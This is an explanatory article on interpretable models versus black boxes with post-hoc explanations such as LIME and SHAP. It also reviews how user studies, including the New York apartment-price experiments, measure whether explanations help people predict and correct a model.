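# How model complexity and explanation method affect human performance with machine learning models

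## What are interpretable models, black boxes and explanations?

In machine learning, a computer uses past cases to build a predictive model, which turns facts about a new case into an estimate. Banks use such models to predict whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, and some American courts to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Often a person makes the final decision and considers the model's output along with other information.

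What people can do with a model's output may depend on the model. Some models are short enough to read in a minute, while others contain millions of numbers, and a separate program explains what they did in a particular case. Researchers in two overlapping fields, interpretable machine learning and explainable AI (XAI), have long argued over which arrangement serves people better. Over the past decade, researchers have also tested this by measuring whether participants can predict a model's output, notice its mistakes and make better decisions.

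Researchers define interpretability and explainability in different ways. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects the differing definitions in an appendix table, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) uses the two words interchangeably. A small example makes the important distinctions easier to see.

### Models a person can read

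An estate agent might hold records like these:

| Apartment | Floor area (m²) | Distance to center (km) | Sale price ($1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 | 290 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 310 |
| C | 110 | 6 | 490 |

Each input that a model uses is a feature, so floor area and distance are features here, and the sale price is what the model has to predict. Data in this shape, with one row per case and one column per feature, is tabular data. Suppose that a computer, after going through many such sales, settles on a linear formula (in thousands of dollars):

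price = 100 + 4 × area − 10 × distance

For the three apartments the formula gives 280, 320 and 480. Each prediction misses the true price by 10, so the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predictions and true values, is 10, or $10,000. The formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough to read directly. An extra square meter adds $4,000 to the predicted price, an extra kilometer takes off $10,000, and anyone can reproduce the prediction by hand. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that coefficients lose their plain meaning when features are correlated. If the number of rooms were added to the formula, area and rooms would share one effect, and neither coefficient alone would show its full size.

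A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person checks in order. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that an algorithm called CORELS derived from Florida data. The complete model predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or else is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or else has more than three prior offenses. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest.

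A decision tree arranges questions in branches. For the apartments, a tree could first check whether the floor area exceeds 90 m² and, if so, predict 490. Otherwise, it could check whether the center lies within 5 km, then predict 290 or 310. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list trees, rules and linear models as the small set that researchers generally accept as interpretable. They add that each path from the top of a tree to one of its ends is equivalent to an if-then rule.

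A generalized additive model keeps the sum in the linear formula but swaps each coefficient for a curve:

price = b + f1(area) + f2(distance)

The curve f1 might rise steeply up to 60 m² and then flatten, while f2 might fall over the first few kilometers and then barely change. To get a prediction, a person reads the contribution of the apartment's area from one graph and the contribution of its distance from the other, then adds both to the constant b. Curves can fit the data more closely than straight lines, but each bend gives the reader more to take in.

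### Models a person cannot follow

A random forest consists of many decision trees. Burkart, Robert and Huber explain in *Are you sure?* that the computer trains each tree on a different sample of the data and combines their answers, so that the result does not depend on any single tree. To predict a price, the forest averages the trees' predictions. A person can still read any one tree, but a forest may contain a thousand of them, each with its own questions and thresholds, so no short chain of reasons connects an apartment to its predicted price.

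A neural network passes the features through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a nonlinear function to the result (for example, turning negative values into zero) and sends the output to the next layer. A single unit is hardly more complicated than the linear formula above, but the stacked layers make the network hard to interpret. Every unit in the first layer combines floor area with distance, and each later layer combines the results again, so no single weight represents the effect of floor area. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, attribute the difficulty to the number of weights, which is often in the millions and exceeds what human short-term memory can hold. Even the designers of such a system cannot say why a given input led to a given output.

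Neural networks are now strong competitors to other methods on tabular data. TabPFN and TabICL take a table of past cases as input and predict new rows without training on the specific task. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) describes their predictions as strong but notes that they don't provide feature contributions that directly determine the result.

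A model can also be a black box because its formula is kept secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin takes its documentation as a sign that the formula would be interpretable if the company published it. COMPAS is still a black box to a judge, because a black box is any model whose workings the user cannot see or cannot follow.

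### Complexity and explanation are separate choices

It is tempting to sort models into simple ones that need no explanation and complex ones that do. That runs together how complex the model is and where its explanation comes from. Model complexity is the amount a reader must handle to follow a model: features, rules, tree depth, new concepts, bends in a curve. A built-in explanation is one that a person reads off the model itself, which makes it exact. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after training. All four combinations exist:

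| | Built-in explanation | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | The two-feature price formula, with its coefficients on screen | The same formula, whose owner keeps it secret, with a separate chart explaining each prediction |
| Complex model | A linear formula with 500 features, with all its coefficients on screen | A random forest with a separate chart explaining each prediction |

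The formula with 500 features is an example of transparent presentation, which means showing users a model's internals whatever the model's size, but hardly anyone could follow it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued against calling whole families of models interpretable, because a deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *ReasonX* (2026) offers explanations for decision trees because trees are often too large for people to understand directly. A study that compares a short formula with a random forest plus explanations changes the model and adds explanations at the same time, so its result cannot show which change mattered.

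The usual ranking of model families by interpretability has some formal support. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares how much computation it takes to answer questions about why a model classified an input as it did. Under standard assumptions, answering them takes strictly less computation for linear and tree-based models than for neural networks, with no clear order between linear models and trees. The effort a person needs to understand a model may not follow the same order, though. Sokol and Vogt find that built-in interpretability has no widely accepted definition, depends on where people use the model, and is not clearly separate from post-hoc explanation.

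A global explanation covers the whole model. The coefficients of the price formula, for example, apply to every apartment. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model predicted a price of 280 for this apartment. An interpretable model offers both. For a black box, local explanations are easier to produce, and the two most common methods, LIME and SHAP, are local. Both are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in one prediction.

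### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on the idea that a function too tangled to describe as a whole may look almost straight close to one point. LIME therefore fits a simple model around a single case, in five steps:

1. Describe the case x in pieces that a person can recognize, such as the words in a text or the patches in an image.
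2. Make many variations z of the case, often thousands, by randomly switching pieces off.
3. Run the black box f on every variation and record its output.
4. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The width σ sets how far the neighborhood reaches.
5. Fit a linear formula g to the recorded outputs, counting the errors on nearby variations more heavily.

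The whole procedure amounts to choosing the g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z′ lists which pieces are present or absent in the variation, and Ω penalizes the complexity of g. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features that g may use. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In one 2016 demonstration they applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME traced a prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message format and have no connection to religion.

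LIME works on any model because it only needs to run the model, without access to its internals. Its output depends on σ and on how it generates the variations. For a linear black box, it returns a rescaled version of the true slopes. *s-LIME*, a 2022 refinement, shows that for other functions the estimate can be far from the true slope.

### How SHAP works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models by treating the features as players and the prediction as the winnings.

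The calculation begins at a base value, the model's average prediction when none of the features is known. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the prediction that follows. Because that change can depend on which features came earlier, SHAP averages over every possible order. For a feature i among n features, the result is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

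where the sum runs over every set S of other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features there are six orders. A given feature comes first in two of them, so its effect when revealed first gets a weight of one third.

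The SHAP values φᵢ add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. For a linear model with independent features, each φᵢ is the feature's coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. In the table above, the average apartment has 80 m² and lies 6 km out, which gives a base value of 360. Apartment A has 50 m² and lies 2 km out, so its SHAP values are 4 × (50 − 80) = −120 for area and −10 × (2 − 6) = +40 for distance, and its prediction is 360 − 120 + 40 = 280. Area's coefficient of +4 is consistent with its SHAP value of −120 because the coefficient is a rate per square meter, while the SHAP value compares this apartment with the average one.

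v(S) is awkward to compute because most models cannot run with a feature missing. The software has to replace the feature with either a fixed baseline value or an average over many values from the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds that the choice of baseline heavily influences the result and that the criteria for choosing one can be unclear. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, because zero, the mean and the median are all candidates. Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies a short set of fairness conditions, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) shows that this uniqueness means little for explaining models. Researchers have turned the formula into several methods that give very different answers, and some of these methods credit features that the model never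 uses.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a value for every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets, so the software usually works from a sample. Kernel SHAP, one such shortcut, is LIME's regression with the weights that make the fitted coefficients Shapley values. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that eight popular methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, all approximate the black box near one case and differ only in the neighborhood they use and how they score errors. It also proves that no method can be best in every neighborhood.

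### Surrogates, counterfactuals and similar cases

A surrogate model is similar to LIME but approximates the whole black box, not just its behavior near one prediction. It is a small tree or rule list trained on the black box's outputs instead of the true answers, and shown to users as a stand-in for the black box.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Rudin's example is a rejected loan application that would have succeeded if the applicant had $1,000 less debt. This kind of explanation does not score individual features, and several different counterfactuals can be true of the same case.

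An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as malignant tumors that resemble the one being diagnosed. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) connects this approach to how doctors and lawyers check a decision against precedent. The examples are a built-in explanation for a nearest-neighbor model, which predicts from the most similar past cases, but a post-hoc one for a neural network. For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, an overlay highlighting the regions that most influenced the output.

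### One function, three correct answers

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a shop's sales are f = 100·x1·x2, where x1 is the share of the day that the shop is open and x2 is the share of its shelves that hold stock. Sales are 100 when both are 1 and zero when either is 0. The case to explain is (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline.

SHAP needs four values: f(0,0) = 0, f(1,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 0 and f(1,1) = 100. If x1 is raised from 0 to 1 first, the output doesn't change, and raising x2 then adds 100. In the other order, raising x1 adds the 100. SHAP averages the two orders, so each feature gets 50. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) shows that when features have an effect only in combination, SHAP always divides that effect equally among them.

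An idealized form of LIME fits a linear model very close to (1, 1), which gives slopes of 100 and 100. Cutting either opening hours or stock by 1% lowers takings by 1. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) notes that LIME's default software first divides each feature into ranges, so its numbers would look different.

A counterfactual explanation is that setting either feature to 0 would bring the output to 0.

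The three methods therefore give different answers about the importance of opening hours. SHAP gives 50, because it splits a total of 100 between two causes. The slope is 100 per unit and describes a small change. The counterfactual describes one large change and shows that opening hours are decisive. Confusing these answers leads to mistakes. For example, someone who sees "50" and concludes that closing the shop would halve the takings underestimates the loss by a factor of two. The SHAP values also depend on the baseline. Measured from (1, 0), an open shop with empty shelves, they are 0 for opening hours and 100 for stock.

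### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, so a built-in explanation has perfect fidelity by construction. Guidotti and colleagues score fidelity the same way as accuracy, but against the black box's outputs instead of the truth. Suppose a black box gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and a surrogate tree agrees with the black box in 95. The tree's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%.

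Post-hoc methods can be tested on an interpretable model, where the right answer is known. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, using an additive model that identified past heart attacks among 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the model's exact ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Kernel SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it had, and about four of its top ten features were not in the model's own top ten. Neither method fully recovered the model's ranking, though this is only one dataset, and LIME's local fits are not designed to produce overall rankings.

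A high-fidelity explanation may not narrow down which function the model computes. Compare the shop's function with a plain sum, 100·x1 + 100·x2 − 100. At (1, 1) both functions give 100, both have a slope of 100 in each feature, and both drop to 0 if either feature is set to 0. At (2, 2), however, the shop's function gives 400 and the sum gives 300. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems about this kind of ambiguity. An explanation counts as informative there if it leaves a simpler set of functions that could have produced the output. By that standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size, and slopes and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions in general. SHAP becomes informative once the person knows that the tree is shallow. Another remedy is a guarantee that the explanation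 holds throughout a neighborhood of the case.

### The dispute

Rudin concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should not use black boxes with post-hoc explanations where an interpretable model would do. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which 10% of cases to distrust. It can also match the outputs for the wrong reasons. For example, ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race, although COMPAS may rely only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it is largely a myth that simple models are less accurate on tables with meaningful features, and notes that the short CORELS list performs about as well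 as COMPAS on the Florida data. One policy proposal based on this argument would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) also objects that post-hoc explanations approximate a system's outputs without explaining how it reasons.

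People who defend using accurate black boxes with explanations accept most of their critics' premises. Lundberg and Lee observed that the most accurate models for large datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret, and Ribeiro and colleagues valued a method that works on any model, including future ones. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons do not reproduce the process that led to their judgment, and scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. A clinician who can predict how a change in the input would change the output understands something about the system, whatever happens inside it. Hatherley and colleagues admit that explanations can encourage overreliance, which means following the model when it is wrong, but they note that human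 explanations can too, and they suggest countermeasures such as making users commit to their own judgment first. Rudin's argument from fidelity is strongest against explanations that stand in for a whole model. It has less force against a local statement such as a counterfactual, which can be exactly true and still leave most of the model unexplained. Mathematics alone cannot show whether such a partial explanation helps or misleads the person who receives it.

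## How is a person's performance with a model measured?

Researchers run experiments to test whether a partial explanation helps people. In a typical study, participants work through a series of cases, such as apartments to price or hotel reviews to sort into genuine and fake, with a model's output beside each one. The same model can do well on one measure of help and badly on another.

### The measures on one apartment

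Most of the formulas below come from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), a set of experiments in which people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In these formulas, a is the price an apartment sold for and m is the model's prediction. Participants guess what the model will predict (u_m), estimate the price before seeing m (u1), and give a final estimate after seeing it (u2). In studies that ask participants for only one estimate of the price, with m in view, that estimate is u_a.

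Suppose an apartment sold for $1.0 million. A participant first guesses $0.8 million, expects the model to predict $1.15 million, sees that it predicts $1.2 million, and gives a final estimate of $1.1 million.

- Simulation error, |m − u_m|, is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at it. Here it is 0.05.
- Deviation from the model, |m − u_a|, is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's final answer. Here it is 0.1.
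- Weight of advice, |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|, is the share of the distance to the model's answer that the participant moved. Here it is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.
- The error of the final decision, |a − u_a|, is 0.1. That is half the error of the first guess and half the error of the model, which both missed by 0.2.

A weight of advice of 0 means that the participant ignored the model, and 1 means that they adopted its prediction. The measure distinguishes cases that have the same deviation. If the model predicts 1.2, a final answer of 1.1 deviates by 0.1 whether the participant moved there from 0.8 or guessed 1.1 from the start, but the weight of advice is 0.75 in the first case and 0 in the second. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the model's prediction, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left those cases out, and their averages cover only cases where the two differed. When the two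 are nearly equal, the weight can become very large. With the same prediction of 1.2, a first guess of 1.19 followed by a final answer of 1.1 gives a weight of 9, even though the participant moved away from the model.

The first guess also has to be free of the model's influence. In a pilot, participants made their first guess for each apartment after seeing the model's predictions for earlier ones. Those who could read a two-feature formula made guesses closer to the model's predictions before seeing them, probably because they had learned the price per bathroom and per square foot. The final design therefore collected all the first guesses before introducing the model.

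Error detection has no formula of its own. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured it with deviation, the distance between a person's answer and the model's prediction, on apartments with odd layouts, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. A large deviation is good on those apartments, though usually not on ordinary ones. Deviation is an imperfect measure of error detection because it doesn't show whether the person's answer moved toward the true value. If the model predicts 1.2 and the truth is 1.0, an answer of 1.5 deviates by 0.3 but is worse than the model's. Where a true value exists, the error of the person's final answer on the cases that the model got wrong is a better test.

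The measures are simpler for yes-or-no tasks. Simulation is the share of model outputs that participants predict correctly, deviation is the share of cases in which they disagree with the model, and error detection is the share of the model's wrong cases that they answer correctly.

### Why the measures move apart

Keep the participant's numbers as they are and change only the true price:

| True price | Error of first guess (0.8) | Error of model (1.2) | Error of final answer (1.1) |
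|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

Deviation is 0.1 and weight of advice is 0.75 in every row, yet following the model made a perfect first guess worse in the first row and improved a poor one in the last. In the middle row, the participant's final answer was more accurate than the model's only because the first guess was too low and the model's prediction too high. Had the first guess been 1.3, any answer between the guess and the prediction would have been worse than copying the model. Measures of how closely people follow a model therefore can't show how good their decisions are without information about how often, and where, the model is right.

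For a similar reason, understanding a model is different from catching its errors. Under the price formula in the previous section, an apartment of 80 m² that lies 2 km out gets 100 + 320 − 20 = 400, whether or not its roof leaks. A reader who computes 400 exactly has a simulation error of zero, but correcting the prediction requires knowing about the roof, which the formula leaves out. Reading the formula could still help, because the reader can see that the model ignores roofs. In the apartment-price experiments, however, the people who simulated the model best were no better than others at correcting it.

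### Which groups a study has to compare

A final error is hard to interpret on its own, so a study needs four sets of results: the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model's output, and the person with both the output and an explanation. Two early experiments included all four.

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, with 80 participants in each group. The classifier was linear, and the explanation was a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the review. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. The AI was a simulation that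 the researchers set to be right 75% of the time. The figures are the shares of correct answers:

| | Hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | Meals (Buçinca and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 51.1% | 46% |
| Person with the model's answer | 61.9% | 68% |
| Person with the answer and an explanation | 72.5% | 74% |
| Model alone | 87% | 75% |

The difference between the first and second rows is the effect of the model's answer, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of the explanation. Without the second row, the whole rise from 51.1% to 72.5% would seem to come from the heatmap, although about half of it came from the answer alone. Only the last row shows that participants in both experiments could have matched or beaten their own results by copying the model.

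The six-point gain from explanations in the meal task is less certain than it looks, because only 19 people saw the AI's answers without explanations and the statistical test counted each of their 24 answers as if it came from a different person. The ten-point gain in the review task rests on larger groups, but Lai and Tan found that it didn't require a heatmap. Participants who saw only the model's answer and a sentence putting its accuracy at about 87% scored 74.6%.

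Studies of model complexity also need to avoid changing two things at once, as comparing a short formula with an explained random forest does (see the previous section). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided it by giving every group the same predictions for the same apartments and varying only how they presented the model.

### Ratings and stand-in tasks

Asking people whether they trust or like an explanation is easier than measuring what they do with it. Many studies instead replace the real decision with a proxy task, usually simulation, in which participants predict the model's output. Buçinca and colleagues tested both shortcuts by running the meal task in two forms. In the proxy version, 183 participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other version, participants made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had explanations. Everyone who got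 explanations saw two kinds, one showing four similar meals and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognized.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real decision: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
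| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The proxy task showed no difference in performance between the two explanations, and its participants preferred the similar meals. People who made the real decision preferred the ingredient list, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's errors. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this either, because with an AI that is right three times in four, the last two rows give about 74% for similar meals and 73% for ingredient lists.

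Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. The proxy task requires people to study the explanation, but a person making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's answer. In a further study that fits this account, 11 participants had to think aloud while making the real decision, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The evidence comes from one topic and a simulated AI, though Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

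Other ratings have also failed to match behavior. In the first apartment-price experiment, people reported more confidence in the simple, readable model than in the eight-feature black box but followed both equally closely. Only about 42% of Lai and Tan's participants correctly estimated how many reviews they had gotten right.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argued that the right criterion for judging an explanation depends on how it will be used. An engineer looking for faults in a model needs a faithful explanation, while a layperson making a decision may give up some fidelity for brevity. A decision-maker mostly needs to know when the model is likely to err, which simulation does not test, so they proposed asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. By the same logic, simulation suits a rejected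 borrower who wants to know which changes would get a loan approved. The borrower has to predict the model's output, and its accuracy about other borrowers hardly matters. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 user studies and found poorly described tasks, tasks without a context and too little testing with the intended users. They suspect that this is why studies contradict each other on questions such as whether counterfactuals help.

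### The gain achieved and the gain available

Even a well-measured gain is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, supply that yardstick from decision theory. They describe a task by an unknown state s (the review is genuine or fake), the actions a open to the person (flag it or not), a score u(a, s) for each combination, and the information V that the person sees. An ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each state would score, on average,

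R_V = E_v [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

In words, for each piece of information v, take the action with the best expected score, then average over all the v that can occur. With no information about the individual case, the best possible score is a baseline, R_∅. Half of the hotel reviews were fake, so the baseline there is 50%. The framework then asks three things:

- How much could an ideal decision-maker gain from the case itself, R_X − R_∅, where X stands for its features? This is the theoretic value.
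- How much of that would remain to be gained by someone who already knew people's unaided answers? This is the complementary value.
- How much better do people score with the explanation than without it? This is the behavioral value.

LIME, SHAP and similar methods compute their output from the case and the model, so they give an ideal decision-maker no new information about the state. They can only help people who read the case imperfectly or weigh it badly. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman concludes that the task sets the ceiling on performance and that no change of explanation method can raise it. If the ceiling is barely above the baseline, the task cannot show that any explanation is useful.

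People in Lai and Tan's experiment had plenty of room to improve, according to the framework. Their unaided answers were worth about 0.1 above the baseline, roughly a fifth of the theoretic value of about 0.5 that an ideal reader could extract. Heatmaps raised participants' accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13) and examples of similar reviews raised it by 0.08, gains of around a fifth of the theoretic value. That value is only an estimate, because each review is unique and Hullman and colleagues had to group similar reviews to calculate it. A value near 0.5 also implies almost perfect accuracy, well above the classifier's 87%.

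Heatmaps that shaded words at random also raised accuracy, by 0.07, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.10. Random shading carries no information about a review, but Lai and Tan had found that it made people agree more often with the model, which was right 87% of the time, far more often than they were. Agreement alone nearly explains the result with real heatmaps too. Those participants agreed with the model in 78.7% of cases. If they had chosen those cases at random, they would have been right about 71% of the time (0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13%), and they scored 72.5%. The heatmaps therefore raised accuracy mostly by leading people to follow a good model, and they might have led people to follow a bad one too.

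The same reanalysis covers a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. By the framework's estimates, the explanations added almost no information about the answer beyond what people's own judgments contained, and a pilot without explanations could have shown this before the experiment.

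### When participants do not know the task

Researchers can't call a decision bad unless they know what a good one would have been, given what the participant knew. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers concluded that people decided badly in some way, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

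They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants see a flight's details, a model's prediction of whether it will be late, and the model's confidence. Those who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, so the researchers report overreliance. But the researchers never tell participants how common delays are, or whether the confidence refers to the specific prediction, so even a perfect reasoner could not work out when to follow the model.

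The scoring rule matters as much, because the choice with the best average payoff is not always the one most likely to be correct. For example, booking a flight might pay $0.50 if it is on time and cost $1 if it is late, while declining costs $0.50 if the flight would have been on time and pays $0.80 if it would have been late. If p is the chance of a delay, the average payoff in dollars is 0.5 − 1.5p for booking and −0.5 + 1.3p for declining, so declining is better once p exceeds about 36%. For a flight with a 40% chance of delay, a model that picks the likelier outcome predicts "on time", but a participant who declines has chosen well. An analysis that only counts correct calls would usually record this as a failure to follow good advice, because such flights are on time 60% of the time.

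Lai and Tan paid a bonus for each correct answer, so their participants were rewarded for what the analysis measured. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups can still show that one display led to more accurate answers than another. The critique applies to the further claim that participants reasoned badly with the information they had.

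## Does seeing inside a model help people catch its mistakes?

Seeing how a model calculated its answer made its mistakes harder for people to catch in the first of the four apartment-price experiments that supplied most of the measures above. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who ran the experiments, had expected the opposite. They used the other three to check the result and look for its cause. The 3,800 participants were all workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They first circulated the work in 2018 and published the final version in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

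### One set of predictions, four ways to show it

Participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for between 2013 and 2015. The screen listed eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Four groups also had a linear model to help them. The model used either two of the features (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group.

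Participants with a black-box model still knew which features it used. Arrows ran from those features to a box marked "model", and everyone had to answer a question about the number of features before starting. The groups with a visible model also saw its coefficients and read a plain description of the arithmetic.

To make both versions of the model predict the same prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues fitted the two-feature formula and rounded its coefficients. They then kept those coefficients and the constant in the eight-feature formula and fitted coefficients for the other six features. Each formula explained 82% of the variance in sale prices. The researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the two rounded predictions matched.

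Each participant practiced on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction, estimating the sale price and then learning the true price. For each of the twelve test apartments that followed, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the sale price themselves. Ten of these apartments had ordinary layouts. The other two had more bathrooms than bedrooms and always came last, because people tend to trust a model less after they see it make a mistake.

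### How the formula prices a third bathroom

The two-feature formula, in dollars, was

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

One of the odd apartments had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and $726,000 for the floor area, then subtracts the constant to get $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom and the same floor area, the price would be $816,000, which is $700,000 less.

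The formula's estimate is too high because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the apartment's other features. In ordinary apartments, extra bathrooms come with extra space. Among the 20 ordinary apartments in the experiment, every one with two bathrooms had at least 1,140 square feet, and none had three. The coefficient for bathrooms probably reflects some of the value of the larger, better apartments that tend to have several bathrooms. Adding features to the formula barely helps. The eight-feature version includes the number of bedrooms but still gives about $1,476,000, because it adds up a separate contribution for each feature and cannot adjust for an unusual combination.

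The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no sale price, and the claim that the model overprices it rests on their judgment. The other unusual apartment was real, and its sale price supports that judgment. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and it sold for $649,000, while the two-feature formula predicted $1,190,000 and the eight-feature formula about $1,100,000. Because the two predictions round to different prices, the real apartment does not allow a fair comparison between the two-feature and eight-feature groups.

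### Experiment 1: the visible model was easier to predict and harder to correct

The first three columns of results are in thousands of dollars and cover the ten ordinary apartments. The last column is the average estimate for the invented three-bathroom apartment.

| Model | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error of own estimate | Three-bathroom apartment (model: $1.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
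| Two features, visible | 132 | 155 | 233 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, visible | 261 | 164 | 248 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | 331 | below all four groups |

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the others at predicting its output, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected. The researchers had also expected these people to follow the model more closely than the group with the hidden eight-feature model, but that did not happen. The two groups' final estimates were $155,000 and $151,000 away from the model's price. The study had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so the researchers would probably have detected a large benefit.

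Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely. For the ten ordinary apartments, the model's predictions missed the true sale prices by about $165,000 on average, while participants who saw those predictions missed by $232,000 or more and participants without a model missed by $331,000. Having a model therefore reduced the error by about $100,000, and the way it was presented made almost no difference to that.

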